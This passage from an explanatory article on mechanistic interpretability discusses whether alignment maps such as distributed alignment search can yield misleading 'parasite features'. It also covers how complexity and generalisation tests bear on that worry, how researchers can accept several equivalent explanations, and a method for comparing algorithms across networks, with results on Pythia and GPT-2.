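| Base: "man" | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
| Source: "woman" | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
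| Base with the sum from the source | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The swap changes the verb from "is" to "are" because it joins a neuron that records gender to a separate quantity that controls the verb. This makes the model appear to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in pretrained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

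Méloux and colleagues describe an earlier dispute about similar cases, in which defenders of distributed alignment search replied that its explanations still help people predict and control a network. This is a good defence for someone who only wants to change the verb, but it doesn't support the claim that the model itself connects gender with the verb, because changing g alone has no effect.

### Complexity and new inputs

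Researchers could penalise explanations for complexity instead of banning complex maps. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a feature from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the feature itself, so researchers proposed measuring its capacity to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or preferring probes with short descriptions. They never agreed on one solution, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy for alignment maps either.

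Still, complexity is a more meaningful measure here than it was for formulas in a table, because the network's next layer has to start from the activations it receives, while someone using a table can choose to start from a column of x or of x cubed. In a standard network, the next layer first takes weighted sums of those activations. If a map needs eight layers of its own to find a feature, the next layer can't use that feature directly, though later layers might still calculate it.

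If the same kind of map works equally well on a network before and after training, its success is weak evidence of what the network learned. A linear map that succeeds only after training is better evidence. But even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that these maps can partly learn the task too.

Another reply is to test a map on new kinds of input. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a program can learn it from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the Pythia experiments, accuracy on the new names was low. A map with a separate entry for each case also fails on new inputs, as the odd-or-even map would if the network received the number 4. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that questions about which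 maps to allow are best explored together with generalisation and prediction.

This reply works well against maps that memorise, but less well against parasite features. In the example with "man" and "woman", the extra neuron records the gender of every subject, so the misleading map would also work on new nouns. An experimenter would have to change n and g separately to expose the map.

Srinivas proposes training networks so that their internal features are less arbitrary, though this doesn't help with models that already exist. The proposal is based on experience with gradients. Two models can agree on infinitely many inputs and still have very different gradients, but training a model to be smooth makes its gradients more meaningful. Similar constraints might work for internal features, but Srinivas leaves open which ones.

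### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. If people only need to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations can be good enough.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest a stricter form of this tolerance in *Position*. They say researchers should report which explanations their experiments can't distinguish, and claim only what those explanations have in common. For example, swapping a neuron's activations can't distinguish x from x cubed, but predicting the neuron's value can.

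Joshi and colleagues apply this to language models that refuse harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher can say that the layer contains information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also say that they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that this layer is *the* refusal mechanism.

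Researchers can also compare networks without naming their algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means that one cannot tell the two networks apart from their activations.

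One test of the method used networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had also found that the two families solve this task with different circuits.

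The method measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into the other's. If one network stored x and the other stored x cubed, the match would be imperfect, because x cubed is not a linear function of x. A low score may therefore arise because the networks store the same variable in different forms, and a researcher would have to allow for non-linear conversions of single variables before concluding that the algorithms differ.
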